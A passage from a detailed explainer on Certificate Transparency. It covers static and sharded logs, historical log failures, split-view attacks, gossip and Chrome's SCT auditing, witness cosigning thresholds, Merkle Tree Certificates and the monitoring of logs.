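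MerkleMap also objects that static logs shift work to readers, who can no longer send a certificate's hash and get a proof back. To read a range of entries, they must download several files and extract the data themselves. This is true, but the SCT normally includes the entry's number, and monitors need all the entries anyway. Valsorda estimated that a monitor with a fast connection could copy an entire log in a couple of hours, and that static logs need almost 80% less bandwidth than older logs.

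An RFC 6962 log supplies each certificate with the chain of certificates linking it to a recognised CA, so that the CA can't deny responsibility. The first version of Sunlight instead left readers to rebuild the chain from a list of issuers. Ayer warned that two programs might build different chains from the same data, and Valsorda changed the format to identify the exact chain. Ayer then wrote a program that translates a static log's files into RFC 6962 replies, and found it "very straightforward".

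Three operators of older logs had also put caches of tiles in front of their databases by 2025, and Yang (2026) reported in *Optimizing RFC 6962 CT Log Data Acquisition Efficiency* that the CA TrustAsia now offered its older-style logs in tile form. The evidence supports the designers on reading a whole log, though MerkleMap is right that static logs make a single lookup harder.

Laurie liked the static design but worried about reliability, because each Sunlight log accepts certificates through a single machine. Valsorda replied that if one log is down, CAs can use another. Tuscolo's log for late 2025 finished with 100% uptime by Google's measurements, while Gouda, run by the small company IPng Networks, was at about 98.89% in March 2026, just below the required 99% (van Pelt, *Gouda Availability*, 2026). The operators of both logs are newcomers, which suggests that lower costs are attracting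 more organisations, though only a few so far.

### Logs with an end date

An append-only log can't delete anything and would grow forever if it accepted every certificate, so each log takes only certificates that expire within a set period. Tuscolo2025h2, for example, took those expiring in the second half of 2025. Once that period was over, browsers would reject every certificate in the log as expired, and its operator, Geomys, could close it. If operators split logs by date of issue instead, they would have to keep each log open until its longest-lived certificate expired.

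Engineers call each such log a shard. Let's Encrypt considered returning to year-long shards when it switched to Sunlight, because database size no longer mattered. Ayer objected that a monitor starting late would have to download more expired certificates, and said he would prefer three-month shards if certificate lifetimes fell to 90 days. Certificate lifetimes will fall to 47 days by March 2029, and Ristić expects this to at least double the number of certificates.

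Google removes a shard from Chrome's list after the shard's expiry period ends, and the operator may then shut it down. Valsorda (2026) reported in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* that Geomys stopped accepting entries to that shard on 13 January and took it offline on 19 January, while Chrome still listed it as usable. Monitors would have raised alarms about a log they couldn't read. Geomys put the files back online the same day. DeBlasio explained that Chrome's policy didn't allow operators to close a log that was still on the list, and apologised for not having made this clear.

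Preserving the entries depends mostly on goodwill. Tuscolo2025h2 exceeded the Internet Archive's limit of 1,100 gigabytes per item, so Geomys offers it through the file-sharing system BitTorrent. In May 2026 DigiCert gave nine days' notice that it would close several old logs (Roos, *DigiCert*, 2026). Valsorda wanted to archive two of them, but each needed four million requests, which would have taken about a month and a half at DigiCert's limit of one request per second. DigiCert postponed the closure and relaxed the limit, and he finished the download in four days. Losing an archive would hamper research into past mis-issuance, but no browser would accept the certificates, because they have expired.

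### How logs fail

Chrome tests logs for availability, missing certificates and consistency, and its engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours (Acer, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, 2025). Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log:

| Failure | Cases | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Log issued an SCT but never added the certificate | 6 | 6 |
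| Log added certificates after the deadline | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Checkpoints that contradict each other or the entries | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data | 1 | 1 |
| Entry that doesn't match the tree | 1 | 1 |
| Exposed signing key | 1 | 1 |

None of the 23 failures involved an operator caught hiding a false certificate. Ayer attributed 12 of them to late merging or unsuitable storage. He estimated that three precautions would have prevented between 12 and 18 of the 23: signing SCTs only after storing the new checkpoint, keeping the data in tiles, and using software that catches configuration mistakes.

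**A flipped bit.** On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitoring software calculated the top hash of the first 65,569,149 entries in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, and it didn't match the log's checkpoint. He traced the mismatch to a single entry. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how he flipped each bit of that entry's correct hash in turn until he got the value in the log's tree. The log's hash had one wrong bit, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

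DigiCert had no way to repair the log. To keep the wrong hash, it would have needed a certificate that produced that hash, and nobody knows how to construct one. Correcting the hash would have changed the top hash, but DigiCert had already signed a checkpoint with the old one. A second checkpoint for the same entries would have looked like an attempt to alter the log's history. Every later checkpoint would have the same error.

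Errors in data outside the tree are easier to fix. Cloudflare's Raio logs stored incomplete certificate chains, but *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* explains that the tree's hashes don't cover those chains, so Cloudflare could rewrite them.

Browsers retired Yeti 2022 without breaking any websites, because its old SCTs still counted towards the required number and each affected certificate also had one from another log. A certificate stops working only if all its logs fail before it expires. Because of the cryptography, a single wrong bit can end a log, but websites keep working because browser makers planned for logs to fail.

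In May 2020 an attacker used a flaw in a program called Salt to break into the system that managed the servers of DigiCert's CT2 log. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, initially reported that the log's signing key had been compromised. He later wrote that the attacker probably hadn't taken the key, but that DigiCert couldn't prove this. Anyone with the key could sign signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) for certificates that were in no log.

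Chrome nevertheless retired CT2 in the usual way. Refusing all its SCTs would have broken millions of certificates, according to *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020). Chrome even counted SCTs from the roughly 24 hours between the break-in and the log's closure toward the required number. The risk was limited because a certificate with a forged CT2 signature would still need an SCT from a log that Chrome currently accepted. O'Brien said that Chrome treats nearly every log failure as if it were deliberate because it can't tell deliberate failures from accidental ones.

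Google's Aviator log missed its deadline for adding certificates in 2016. Google closed it to new entries, but its earlier SCTs remained valid. Sectigo's Sabre 2025h1 log also missed its deadline in October 2024, when it took nearly 28 hours to add one certificate, judging by the times in Ayer (2024), *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation*. Chrome's team agreed that the log should stop issuing SCTs until it had cleared the backlog.

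Static logs still build a Merkle tree, and a mistake in the tree is just as permanent. A bug in TesseraCT put wrong data into two entries of IPng's Halloumi2026h2 log. IPng retired the log on 8 September 2025 and started a replacement. The damage was small because browsers had not yet begun accepting the log.

On 8 August 2026, somebody who copies certificates between logs increased their submissions to the Tuscolo2026h2 log from about 20 a second to between 100 and 400. Sunlight, the log's software, uses a database to recognise certificates it already has, and Geomys had not tuned it for this load. Valsorda (2026) explains in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* that slow lookups delayed the sequencing of new entries by up to 30 seconds at a time. For half an hour, the log rejected most submissions, and some took up to 80 seconds. Valsorda missed the alarm because his phone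 had run out of battery, so a colleague handled the problem alone and ended it by blocking the sender.

In an older log, such a slowdown could have left thousands of signed promises unfulfilled. Tuscolo signed SCTs only for certificates already in its tree, and CAs whose submissions it rejected could use another log. Readers could download its files normally, because serving them didn't involve the overloaded database.

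## When a log shows different histories to different people

A log operator who wanted to hide a false certificate could do it in two ways.

### A split view and a broken promise

In a split view, the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows each to different people. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) calls this a partitioning attack. For example, the operator of a log with 1,000 entries might be working with an intruder at a CA.

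1. The intruder has the CA sign a false certificate for a bank.
2. The operator makes two copies of the tree. The false certificate becomes entry 1,001 in one copy, and an ordinary certificate becomes entry 1,001 in the other. The operator signs a checkpoint for each.
3. Victims get the first checkpoint. If they ask for an inclusion proof for the bank's certificate, they get a valid one.
4. Monitors get the second checkpoint. They download all 1,001 entries, calculate the top hash, find that it matches, and see no false certificate.

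The operator must then keep the two groups apart for good, because no later tree can extend both versions.

The operator can instead sign an SCT promising to log the false certificate, and then never add it. This takes less work and is enough to deceive a browser, which doesn't request checkpoints. The operator needs a split view only if somebody might later ask for an inclusion proof.

In both attacks, every log that signs an SCT has to take part, because an honest log would publish the certificate. Under current browser rules, the attacker therefore needs a CA and two or three logs from at least two operators. The attacker needs fewer parties if the CA runs a log, or if someone has a retired log's signing key and can backdate an SCT.

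### Checkpoints that contradict each other

Two checkpoints from the same log can prove that its operator broke the rules. If both cover the same number of entries but have different top hashes, they are sufficient proof. If they cover different numbers of entries, anyone can ask the operator for a consistency proof, which the operator can't produce if the histories conflict. The evidence never expires, and it doesn't matter who presents it, because only somebody with the log's private key could have signed the checkpoints. But one person has to hold both checkpoints, and in a successful split view, each person sees only one.

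Web logs have signed contradictory checkpoints in four known cases, all by accident. Ayer traces the first case, in 2016, to an operator that used the same key for a test log. Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues identify the operator as Izenpe, a CA, in *Aggregation-Based Gossip for Certificate Transparency* (2018). The second case involved a log run by the security company Venafi in 2017, and the other two involved TrustAsia logs in 2020. Nobody has reported a split view on the web that hid a false certificate.

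The Venafi case began on 28 February 2017, when an outage at Amazon's storage service stopped the log's backups. The server later restarted from an old backup and signed a checkpoint for 90,161 entries that left out six recent certificates. Venafi noticed and took the server down about two minutes later, but nine monitors had already fetched the checkpoint. Google's two monitors missed it because their checks fell just before and just after those two minutes. Ayer (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, published the bad checkpoint next to a later one for 90,167 entries, along with the log's failed attempt at a consistency proof.

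Venafi said it had lost no certificates. Laurie, one of the system's designers, argued that, if so, the log had met the intent of the rules and could stay. Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team disagreed, and so did Ayer, who pointed out that a log can't take back a checkpoint. Any program that had received the bad one would keep raising alarms, and making such programs ignore it would require a new system for revoking checkpoints. Chrome disqualified the log.

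TrustAsia cloned its production system for stress tests, and one of the test machines connected to the real logs by mistake. Ayer (2020) reported in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* that the Trust Asia 2021 log had signed checkpoints that contradicted each other. Kurt Roeckx, who had been saving the log's checkpoints, then found that it had signed one for 228,935 entries and, a third of a second later, one for 454,600. Chrome retired both affected logs.

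Monitors caught these faults because they happened to receive both versions. A dishonest operator would show the second version only to the victims, so the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that there have been none.

### Three proposals for gossip

To expose such an operator, a victim's browser would have to pass on what it had seen. RFC 6962 said that all clients should exchange checkpoints, or gossip, and left the method to a later document. Nordberg and colleagues wrote that document as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It has three methods:

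- In SCT feedback, the browser stores the certificates and SCTs it receives from a website and gives them back to the same website on later visits. The website forwards them to auditors. This reveals nothing new about the user, since the website already knows about the visit.
- In STH pollination, browsers leave checkpoints with the websites they visit and pick up checkpoints that other visitors have left. Auditors do the same, so a checkpoint from a split view should eventually reach one.
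- In a trusted auditor relationship, the browser sends everything directly to an auditor that the user trusts with their browsing history.

The draft expired on 18 July 2018, and nobody renewed it. Educated Guesswork describes it as quite complicated and reports no known browser implementation.

One obstacle was that browsers cannot find or contact each other. The first two methods use websites as go-betweens, so websites have to install new software. *SoK* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022), a survey by Google engineers of ways to audit SCTs, cites a measurement that at most 0.015% of domains had set up the addresses for SCT feedback.

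Privacy was another problem. A browser that asks a log for an inclusion proof reveals which certificate it has seen, and so which website the user visited. A checkpoint can reveal nearly as much if the log signs a new one after every few certificates. When Meiklejohn and colleagues polled the main logs every 30 seconds for a week in November 2021, the median growth between checkpoints was 385 entries, but it was less than two in logs for certificates expiring in 2023. The draft proposed sharing only recent checkpoints and ignoring logs that signed too many. *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (agwa.name, 2018) calculates that with one checkpoint an hour and a 14-day age limit, only 336 checkpoints per log would be in circulation, too few to identify anybody's browsing.

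Google tried to get round the privacy problem by sending requests for inclusion proofs through the DNS. A user's DNS server already receives the domain names the user looks up, and the log would receive that server's address instead of the user's. But a browser might request the proof hours later, from a different network and through a different DNS server. Browsers also look up names of websites that the user never opens, so a request for a proof would reveal to the server which ones the user had visited. Google seems to have given up on the idea. Browsers could avoid these requests by keeping their own copy of the logs, but in early 2022 the hashes of the entries alone came to 185.6 gigabytes.

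The last obstacle was that an attacker who controls a victim's connection can both redirect the victim to a false website and block reports. SCT feedback assumes that the interception will eventually end and the browser will then send the stored evidence to the real website. But the attacker may be able to destroy that evidence first. A browser can store only a limited number of SCTs, and a malicious page can load thousands of genuine ones in the background until the browser discards the bad one to make room.

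Dahlberg and colleagues proposed that network equipment do the gossiping. Routers would copy any checkpoints that passed through them unencrypted, and a separate machine would later anonymously request proof from the log that the checkpoints were consistent. To estimate coverage, the researchers traced routes from about 3,500 networks over 20 days. If the 32 most influential networks took part, they would cover 31.6% of clients fetching checkpoints from Google and 58.1% of those fetching them from NORDUnet, a Nordic research network. The figure for Google is lower because its servers are close to most users, with fewer networks in between. The scheme can't help a victim if the attacker controls their whole connection. It also relied on browsers fetching checkpoints through unencrypted DNS, the channel that Google then dropped.

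Gossip is much easier between monitors, which are few and have fixed addresses. By 2018, at least two monitors accepted checkpoints from ct-honeybee, a small program by Ayer that volunteers ran on their computers and phones. It fetched checkpoints from the logs and passed them on.

### What Chrome does instead

In 2021, Chrome introduced sample checks that compare SCTs with Google's own copies of the logs. DeBlasio's 2023 reply to Wang (2022) in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* explained that the procedure depends on the user's setting for Safe Browsing, Google's service for warning people about dangerous websites. If the user has chosen enhanced protection, Chrome uploads the certificate, the SCTs and the website's name for each sampled connection. If the user has switched Safe Browsing off, Chrome doesn't run these checks.

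Most users have the default setting, under which Chrome makes a *k*-anonymous lookup, so Google learns only that the browser is looking up one of *k* entries. Chrome hashes the log entry and sends Google the first part of the hash. Google returns the rest of every hash it knows that starts the same way, and Chrome looks for its own among them. If the entry is missing and the log should have added it by then, Chrome uploads the certificate, the SCTs and the website's name. Chrome makes at most three of these uploads in total for any one user.

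This check can expose both kinds of attack because Google's copy won't contain the certificate, whether the log broke its promise or put the certificate in a version that Google never saw.

But Chrome checks very few connections. Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, asked the Chrome team about the rate because it was 1 in 1,000 in a public design document but 1 in 10,000 in Chrome's code. Chris Thompson, a Chrome engineer, confirmed the rate of 1 in 10,000. Chrome also skips lookups for up to 1,024 popular SCTs that Google sends it in advance, and Thompson expected most users to make few or no checks.

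At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an attack as large as the one that used DigiNotar's Google certificate, which reached 298,140 internet addresses, would trigger about 30 checks if each address stood for one Chrome user with checking switched on. An attack on a single person would almost certainly trigger none. Stark and Thompson (2020) acknowledge this in *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, the design for the first stage, and add that an attacker could also avoid detection by blocking reports, or by watching people's traffic first and sparing those whose browsers send them. In *Retrying and persisting SCT audit reports*, Thompson (2020) proposed making Chrome keep retrying failed reports. The stated aim is "herd immunity", meaning that an attacker who targets many people runs a high risk that one of them will report the certificate, which protects the others.

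*Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) presented the *k*-anonymous lookup, which shortened hashes to 12 bytes, a length chosen to make accidental matches unlikely. Tom Ritter, a co-author of the gossip draft, found a possible way to cheat it. An attacker could generate SCTs until one had the same shortened hash as a genuine entry, and Google would then appear to know the attacker's SCT. DeBlasio replied that the team would probably settle on a longer hash.

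Meiklejohn and colleagues note that the privacy guarantee holds only if Google answers honestly, since Chrome reveals the website whenever Google claims not to know the entry. The limit of three reports is meant to contain this risk. Lehmkuhl, a doctoral student at MIT, found another weakness. More than 95% of page loads go to the million most popular domains, so Google can usually ignore the rest and narrow each lookup to about two likely candidates. DeBlasio agreed that the team had overlooked this but was not very worried, because lookups are rare and don't identify the user's account, and even two candidates leave some doubt.

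In the same exchange, DeBlasio wrote that the check "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack" but works well for catching logs' unintended errors. To be effective against one, Chrome would have to sample several orders of magnitude more connections. Lehmkuhl suggested sampling more connections only for popular websites, with private information retrieval, which lets a server answer a query without learning the query. Thompson said that the existing check had detected unlogged SCTs, most recently from Sectigo's Sabre 2025h1 log when that log missed its deadline in 2024.

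### Rescorla's criticism

Eric Rescorla, who writes Educated Guesswork, considers SCTs only countersignatures because of these gaps in auditing. A browser that can't check a log's promise has to trust the log, and he thinks users would be just as safe if logs simply signed certificates and published them on a website. The specification still calls the logs "untrusted", which he considers wishful thinking.

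Requiring inclusion proofs for all but the newest certificates wouldn't solve this, in his view. A dishonest log can put any date on an SCT, so a false certificate can always look new.

The first version of Rescorla's article said that Certificate Transparency had "more or less given up on public verifiability". Emily Stark of the Chrome team replied that Chrome does audit SCTs, which Rescorla had missed. Ryan Hurst, formerly of Google, argued that these audits had allowed Google to relax its rules on which logs a CA must use. He added that the remaining rules were more about keeping the system healthy than about needing to trust the logs. Rescorla revised the article to say that the system provides "fairly limited public verifiability". He accepted that Google would eventually learn of an unlogged certificate if the attacker used it often enough and couldn't block the reports. But users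 would accept the certificate before then, and everyone would depend on Google to notice it.

Stark and Thompson had anticipated the objection about Google. They conceded that Chrome might replace a rule that relied on Google's logs with an audit that relied on the same Google team. They replied that they had never distrusted the team. They wanted CAs to be able to issue certificates without depending on Google's servers, and other browsers to be able to adopt the system without depending on Google. The first aim has been met, but as far as Rescorla knew in 2023, no other browser had a comparable audit of its own.

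Rescorla is right about targeted attacks, and DeBlasio's assessment a year later agrees. Rescorla's case against the Merkle tree is less clear-cut. The tree let Ayer, who had no special access, use signed checkpoints from Venafi's and TrustAsia's logs to prove that each log's history was inconsistent. But Venafi had still published every certificate it promised to, so the tree made a two-minute error that harmed nobody enough to end the log.

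Even a perfect audit wouldn't protect the first victim, because it starts after the browser has accepted the certificate. To reject a split view before then, a browser would have to require a checkpoint that independent witnesses had already signed.

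## Independent witnesses who countersign a log

Gossip relied on the victim's browser to report what it had seen, over a connection that the attacker might control. Witnesses compare checkpoints before any browser accepts one. A witness is an independent party that signs a log's checkpoint only if it extends the last one the witness saw. A browser that requires several of these signatures, called cosignatures, can check them without contacting anyone.

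### From thousands of witnesses to a handful

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposes that independent witnesses cosign the statements of any organisation whose signature many people rely on, including certificate authorities, logs and publishers of software updates. Someone who steals such an organisation's key can normally sign a false statement and secretly show it to a single victim. If the victim's software also requires cosignatures, the thief must either control enough witnesses or show the false statement to honest ones, who may publish it.

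Their system, CoSi, was meant for very large groups. Thousands of separate signatures would take too long to send and check, so CoSi combines them into one:

1. Each witness has a secret number *x* and a public key *G^x*. (*G* is a public constant, chosen so that nobody can feasibly work out *x* from *G^x*.) For each statement *S*, the witness picks a fresh random number *v* and sends *G^v* to the organisation.
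2. The organisation multiplies all these values together to get *V*, hashes *V* with *S* to get *c*, and sends *c* to the witnesses.
3. Each witness returns *r = v − cx*. The organisation adds these up to get *R*, and the joint signature is the pair (*c*, *R*).
4. A client multiplies the witnesses' public keys together to get *X*, and calculates *G^R · X^c*. The secret parts cancel out, which leaves *V*. The client hashes *V* with *S* and checks that the result is *c*.

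The witnesses pass their values along a tree of connections and add them up as they go, so the organisation doesn't have to deal with each witness separately. In a test with simulated network delays, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. The signature is usually less than 100 bytes. If some witnesses are offline, the signature lists them, and the client decides whether enough remain.

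Anyone can join in gossip, but somebody has to choose the members of a witness group, because otherwise an attacker could enrol a thousand fake witnesses.

Today's logs use only a few witnesses and attach each cosignature separately. Syta and colleagues thought this approach was practical for tens of witnesses, or perhaps a few hundred.

### What a witness does

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* specifies the current method. It comes from C2SP, an open project for cryptographic standards. Suppose a witness last signed a checkpoint when a log had 1,000 entries, and the log now has 1,001.

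1. The log sends the old size (1,000), a consistency proof and the new checkpoint.
2. The witness checks that it knows the log and that the log's signature is valid.
3. It compares the old size with the checkpoint it has stored for that log. If they differ, it refuses and replies with the size it has, so that the log can try again with the right proof.
4. It checks the consistency proof. If the proof fails, the witness refuses, and it may keep the request as possible evidence of misconduct.
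5. It replaces the stored checkpoint with the new one and returns a cosignature that includes the time.

An operator who wants a split view might get the witness to sign the version with the false certificate. If the operator then submits the other version, the witness refuses to sign it because it already has a different top hash for 1,001 entries. It would also refuse to sign any later checkpoint of that version.

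The witness has to compare and store checkpoints in one uninterrupted operation. Otherwise it could sign a checkpoint for 1,005 entries, finish a slower request for 1,001, and store the smaller checkpoint last. Its stored checkpoint would then no longer cover the last four entries, so it could sign a different version of them.

A witness keeps one checkpoint per log and never downloads the entries, so it needs very few resources to run. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda added witnesses to a small directory of encryption keys by changing a few dozen lines of code, and the witnesses delayed each new entry by less than a second.

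The client receives the inclusion proof, the checkpoint and the cosignatures together. It already has the log's and witnesses' public keys and a rule for how many cosignatures it needs, so it can check everything offline. This removes two of the obstacles to gossip: an attacker gains nothing by blocking the client's other connections, and no server learns what the user looked up.

The time in the cosignature prevents a less obvious attack, described in the design notes of Sigsum (2021), a project that builds logs for software signatures. A log can get every checkpoint properly cosigned but keep giving one monitor an old checkpoint. Clients then accept a false entry that this monitor hasn't seen, and nobody can prove misconduct because all the checkpoints are consistent. A monitor that checks the time will notice that its checkpoint is out of date. Valsorda forgot this check in his first version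 and needed about 15 more lines to add it.

### How many cosignatures are enough

Suppose a log has *n* witnesses, and *f* of them are dishonest and will sign anything. A client accepts a checkpoint with *k* cosignatures, and a monitor accepts one with *m*. To show them different histories, the operator needs *k* cosignatures on one checkpoint and *m* on the other. Each dishonest witness can sign both, but each of the *n − f* honest ones will sign only one. The operator can therefore collect at most 2*f* + (*n − f*) = *n + f* cosignatures, and a split view is impossible if

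*k + m > n + f*

because at least one honest witness would have to sign both checkpoints.

Valsorda's directory has three witnesses, and its clients require two cosignatures. If monitors also require two, every client and monitor rely on at least one witness in common, so they can't be shown conflicting checkpoints as long as all three witnesses are honest. A single dishonest witness could sign both checkpoints, while one honest witness signs the client's and the other signs the monitor's. If monitors require all three cosignatures, they have at least two witnesses in common with each client, so the directory can tolerate one dishonest witness.

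Valsorda writes that clients are safe unless a quorum of witnesses (here, two) colludes with the log. With three witnesses, that is true only if monitors see all three cosignatures, but his own monitoring command accepts two. One of the witnesses also belongs to his firm, Geomys, which runs the log. A dishonest Geomys could cosign two conflicting histories and get a different honest witness to cosign each. This is a weakness of a demonstration, and it would disappear if monitors required all three cosignatures.

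His other example has ten witnesses, of which a client needs three. The log then keeps working even if seven are offline, but monitors need many more cosignatures than clients:

| Dishonest witnesses | Cosignatures a monitor needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | no number is enough |

Valsorda's figure of at least eight thus assumes that all ten are honest. Three dishonest witnesses could satisfy the client on their own. Syta and colleagues gave a more cautious rule, under which 3*f* + 1 witnesses can tolerate *f* dishonest ones if everybody requires 2*f* + 1 cosignatures. With ten witnesses, everybody would require seven cosignatures, and three witnesses could be dishonest. But the log would stop if four witnesses went offline.

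The C2SP specification doesn't yet define how monitors should get the extra cosignatures. A log could collect them in the background, or monitors could ask the witnesses directly, which would give the witnesses more work. Clients and monitors also have to rely on the same group of witnesses. If they trust entirely different ones, a log can show clients one tree and monitors another without anybody noticing, according to a message on Sigsum's mailing list.

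### What a witness does not check

C2SP's *tlog cosignature* specification defines a cosignature as a witness's statement that it verified a checkpoint's consistency. The witness receives only hashes, so it can't check whether an entry is true or lawful, or whether the operator left out something that belonged in the log. An operator could also get a tree cosigned and then refuse to publish one of its entries. A monitor would detect the missing entry but couldn't read its contents.

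Syta and colleagues suggested that witnesses could also check certificates against the rules for a domain, or rebuild a program from its source code to see whether it matched the published version. For slow checks, they proposed two cosignatures, one to confirm that the witness had seen a statement and another to confirm that it had validated it. The C2SP protocol has only the equivalent of the first cosignature. This makes it much less ambitious, but lets one witness serve logs of almost any kind. Judging the entries requires different knowledge for each kind of log, and the Transparency.dev blog post *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* leaves that to monitors.

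### The witnesses of 2026

A log's operator no longer has to approach each witness separately, because the Witness Network, a public directory, keeps open lists of logs that witnesses load automatically. Valsorda proposed adding his log to the test list and supplied its public key, a contact address and the expected number of requests per day. A handful of witnesses then started accepting its checkpoints.

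Most of the witnesses that use these lists are for testing. Google's TrustFabric team, which also maintains Google's certificate logs, runs one witness for development and one for staging, where changes are tried before production. It is still preparing its production witness. The team warns people not to rely on the development witness for any reason, but that witness is one of the three in Valsorda's directory. IPng also has one witness for testing and one for staging. It has tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs and promises to support both until December 2029, but its production witness has no launch date. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a server that runs the newest development version of its software, may well have bugs, and has no alerts that would wake anyone at night.

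Sigsum does have a policy for production use, whose three witnesses belong to Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad (which sells a privacy service) and Tillitis (Rudberg, 2026, *Named policies for Sigsum*). All three companies have the same parent company, which Rudberg acknowledges as a weakness. The witnesses count as three in the arithmetic above only if the parent company can't make them act together.

The ArmoredWitness project has a similar problem with independence. TrustFabric first had volunteers run witness software on their own machines, but found it hard to keep the software and the lists of logs up to date. It then designed a small device with open-source hardware and software, and recorded the device's firmware in a transparency log. Custodians around the world hold fifteen of these devices, but Transparency.dev counts them as one "reputational unit" because TrustFabric operates the network.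 Keeping the devices in different places protects the network against a fire or a theft, but a client should not treat their fifteen cosignatures as coming from fifteen independent witnesses.

The protocol is therefore more mature than the institutions that run witnesses. Anyone can set up a witness cheaply, but in 2026 it was still hard to find even three production witnesses with separate owners.

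### Merkle Tree Certificates

Website certificates don't use cosignatures yet, since browsers still accept SCTs. Quantum computers may change that, because they could eventually forge the signatures that certificates, logs and witnesses use today, and signatures that should withstand them are much larger. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares today's 64-byte signatures with the 2,420-byte signatures of ML-DSA-44, a new standard. A certificate with one signature from its CA and two SCTs would carry 7,260 bytes of signatures instead of 192. Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that simply switching to the new signatures would push the data exchanged at the start of a connection past 10 kilobytes and break about 5% of connections.

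Merkle Tree Certificates reverse the present order, in which a CA signs a certificate and then sends it to somebody else's log. Each CA would keep its own log of everything it issues. To issue a certificate, it would add an entry and sign a checkpoint, and this one signature would vouch for every entry in the tree. Other organisations, called cosigners, would check that the log only grows, and could also keep a full copy of it. The website would then get one or both of two kinds of certificate:

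- A standalone certificate contains the entry, an inclusion proof, and signatures from the CA and the cosigners. Any browser that supports the system and trusts those signers can check it.
- A landmark-relative certificate contains the entry and an inclusion proof, but no signatures. It works only in a browser that has recently received the top hash of that part of the log, and the website has to wait a while for it.

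Only the landmark-relative form saves much space when a connection opens. A standalone certificate with three ML-DSA-44 signatures carries 7,260 bytes of signatures, while a landmark-relative certificate replaces them with an inclusion proof, which takes 640 bytes for a tree of about a million certificates. Both forms make the logs smaller, because entries omit signatures and store only a hash of the website's public key. CAs could also delete entries that expired long ago, so they wouldn't need to start a new log every six months.

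The browser would get an inclusion proof instead of a log operator's promise to include the certificate, which the operator could break. A CA could still attempt a split view if enough cosigners helped. If a cosigner keeps a full copy of the log, monitors can also read entries that the CA tries to withhold.

Benjamin and colleagues work at Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys, so the design has support from two of the main browser makers. The IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)* page lists version 08 of the draft, dated 1 November 2026, which was still a working group document, not a finished standard. Cloudflare's *Keeping the Internet fast and secure* (2025) announced an experiment with Chrome in which an ordinary certificate backs up every connection that uses the new kind.

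Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) says that Chrome has no immediate plan to accept traditional certificates from public CAs that use the larger signatures. Chrome plans to invite operators of established certificate logs to help start public use of the new certificates in the first quarter of 2027, and to open a separate trust store for those certificates in the third quarter. *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Apple has also committed to the format and added a three-cosignature rule.

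CAs are also preparing. According to Zorz's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026), Cloudflare is setting up its own CA and has applied to four of the programmes that decide which CAs software trusts. It aims to be ready to issue Merkle Tree Certificates by the end of March 2027 (GeekRadar, *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next*, 2026). Let's Encrypt has a contract worth more than €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency to develop a CA for these certificates through 2027 (Let's Encrypt, 2026). Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* reports that Google's staging witnesses already return ML-DSA cosignatures, and that the TrustFabric team planned to have its first software for CA logs and full copies of them ready by late 2026.

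Google wants aspiring CAs to prove their reliability by first serving as cosigners that keep full copies of logs. That would increase the number of cosigners, but many would be current or aspiring CAs checking their competitors. Google is also considering whether to permanently publish the evidence that a certificate applicant controls a domain. Outsiders could then check whether the CA had good grounds for an entry, which they can't learn from a cosignature.

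## Who reads the logs, and how well

Witnesses and auditors check how a log's operator behaves, but they leave it to monitors to look for false certificates among the entries. Valsorda considers transparency logs "useless without monitoring". Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares an unread log to security cameras in a shop where nobody watches the screens. The recording may help explain a theft, but only after the thief has left.

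*Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divides a monitor's work into three stages. The monitor first downloads every new entry from the logs it has chosen to follow. It then parses each certificate and indexes it by the domain names it contains. Finally, it answers searches or alerts customers when a new certificate matches their domain. A monitor watching example.com should find certificates for that name, for subdomains such as login.example.com, and for \*.example.com.

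The monitor can't determine whether a matching certificate is false. If a bank's new hosting company orders a certificate from a CA the bank has never used, the log entry may look just like one for a certificate that an intruder obtained. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, notes that the decision depends on what the customer knows. The bank therefore has to compare the alert with its own records.

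### A few readers for billions of entries

Anyone may run a monitor, but Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* that this was impractical for ordinary domain owners. In October 2018, the 88 public logs they found held 2.87 billion entries, or about 16 terabytes. Chrome then required an SCT from a Google log, so a monitor covering only Chrome needed to read only nine Google logs, but even those were growing by 28 gigabytes a day. Under the present two-operator rule, a monitor can safely skip only one operator's logs.

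The logs have since grown more than fortyfold. In 2026, the search service *Certificate Transparency Search* (ctlogs.dev) counted 127.4 billion entries. These cover 30.1 billion different certificates, because most are in several logs.

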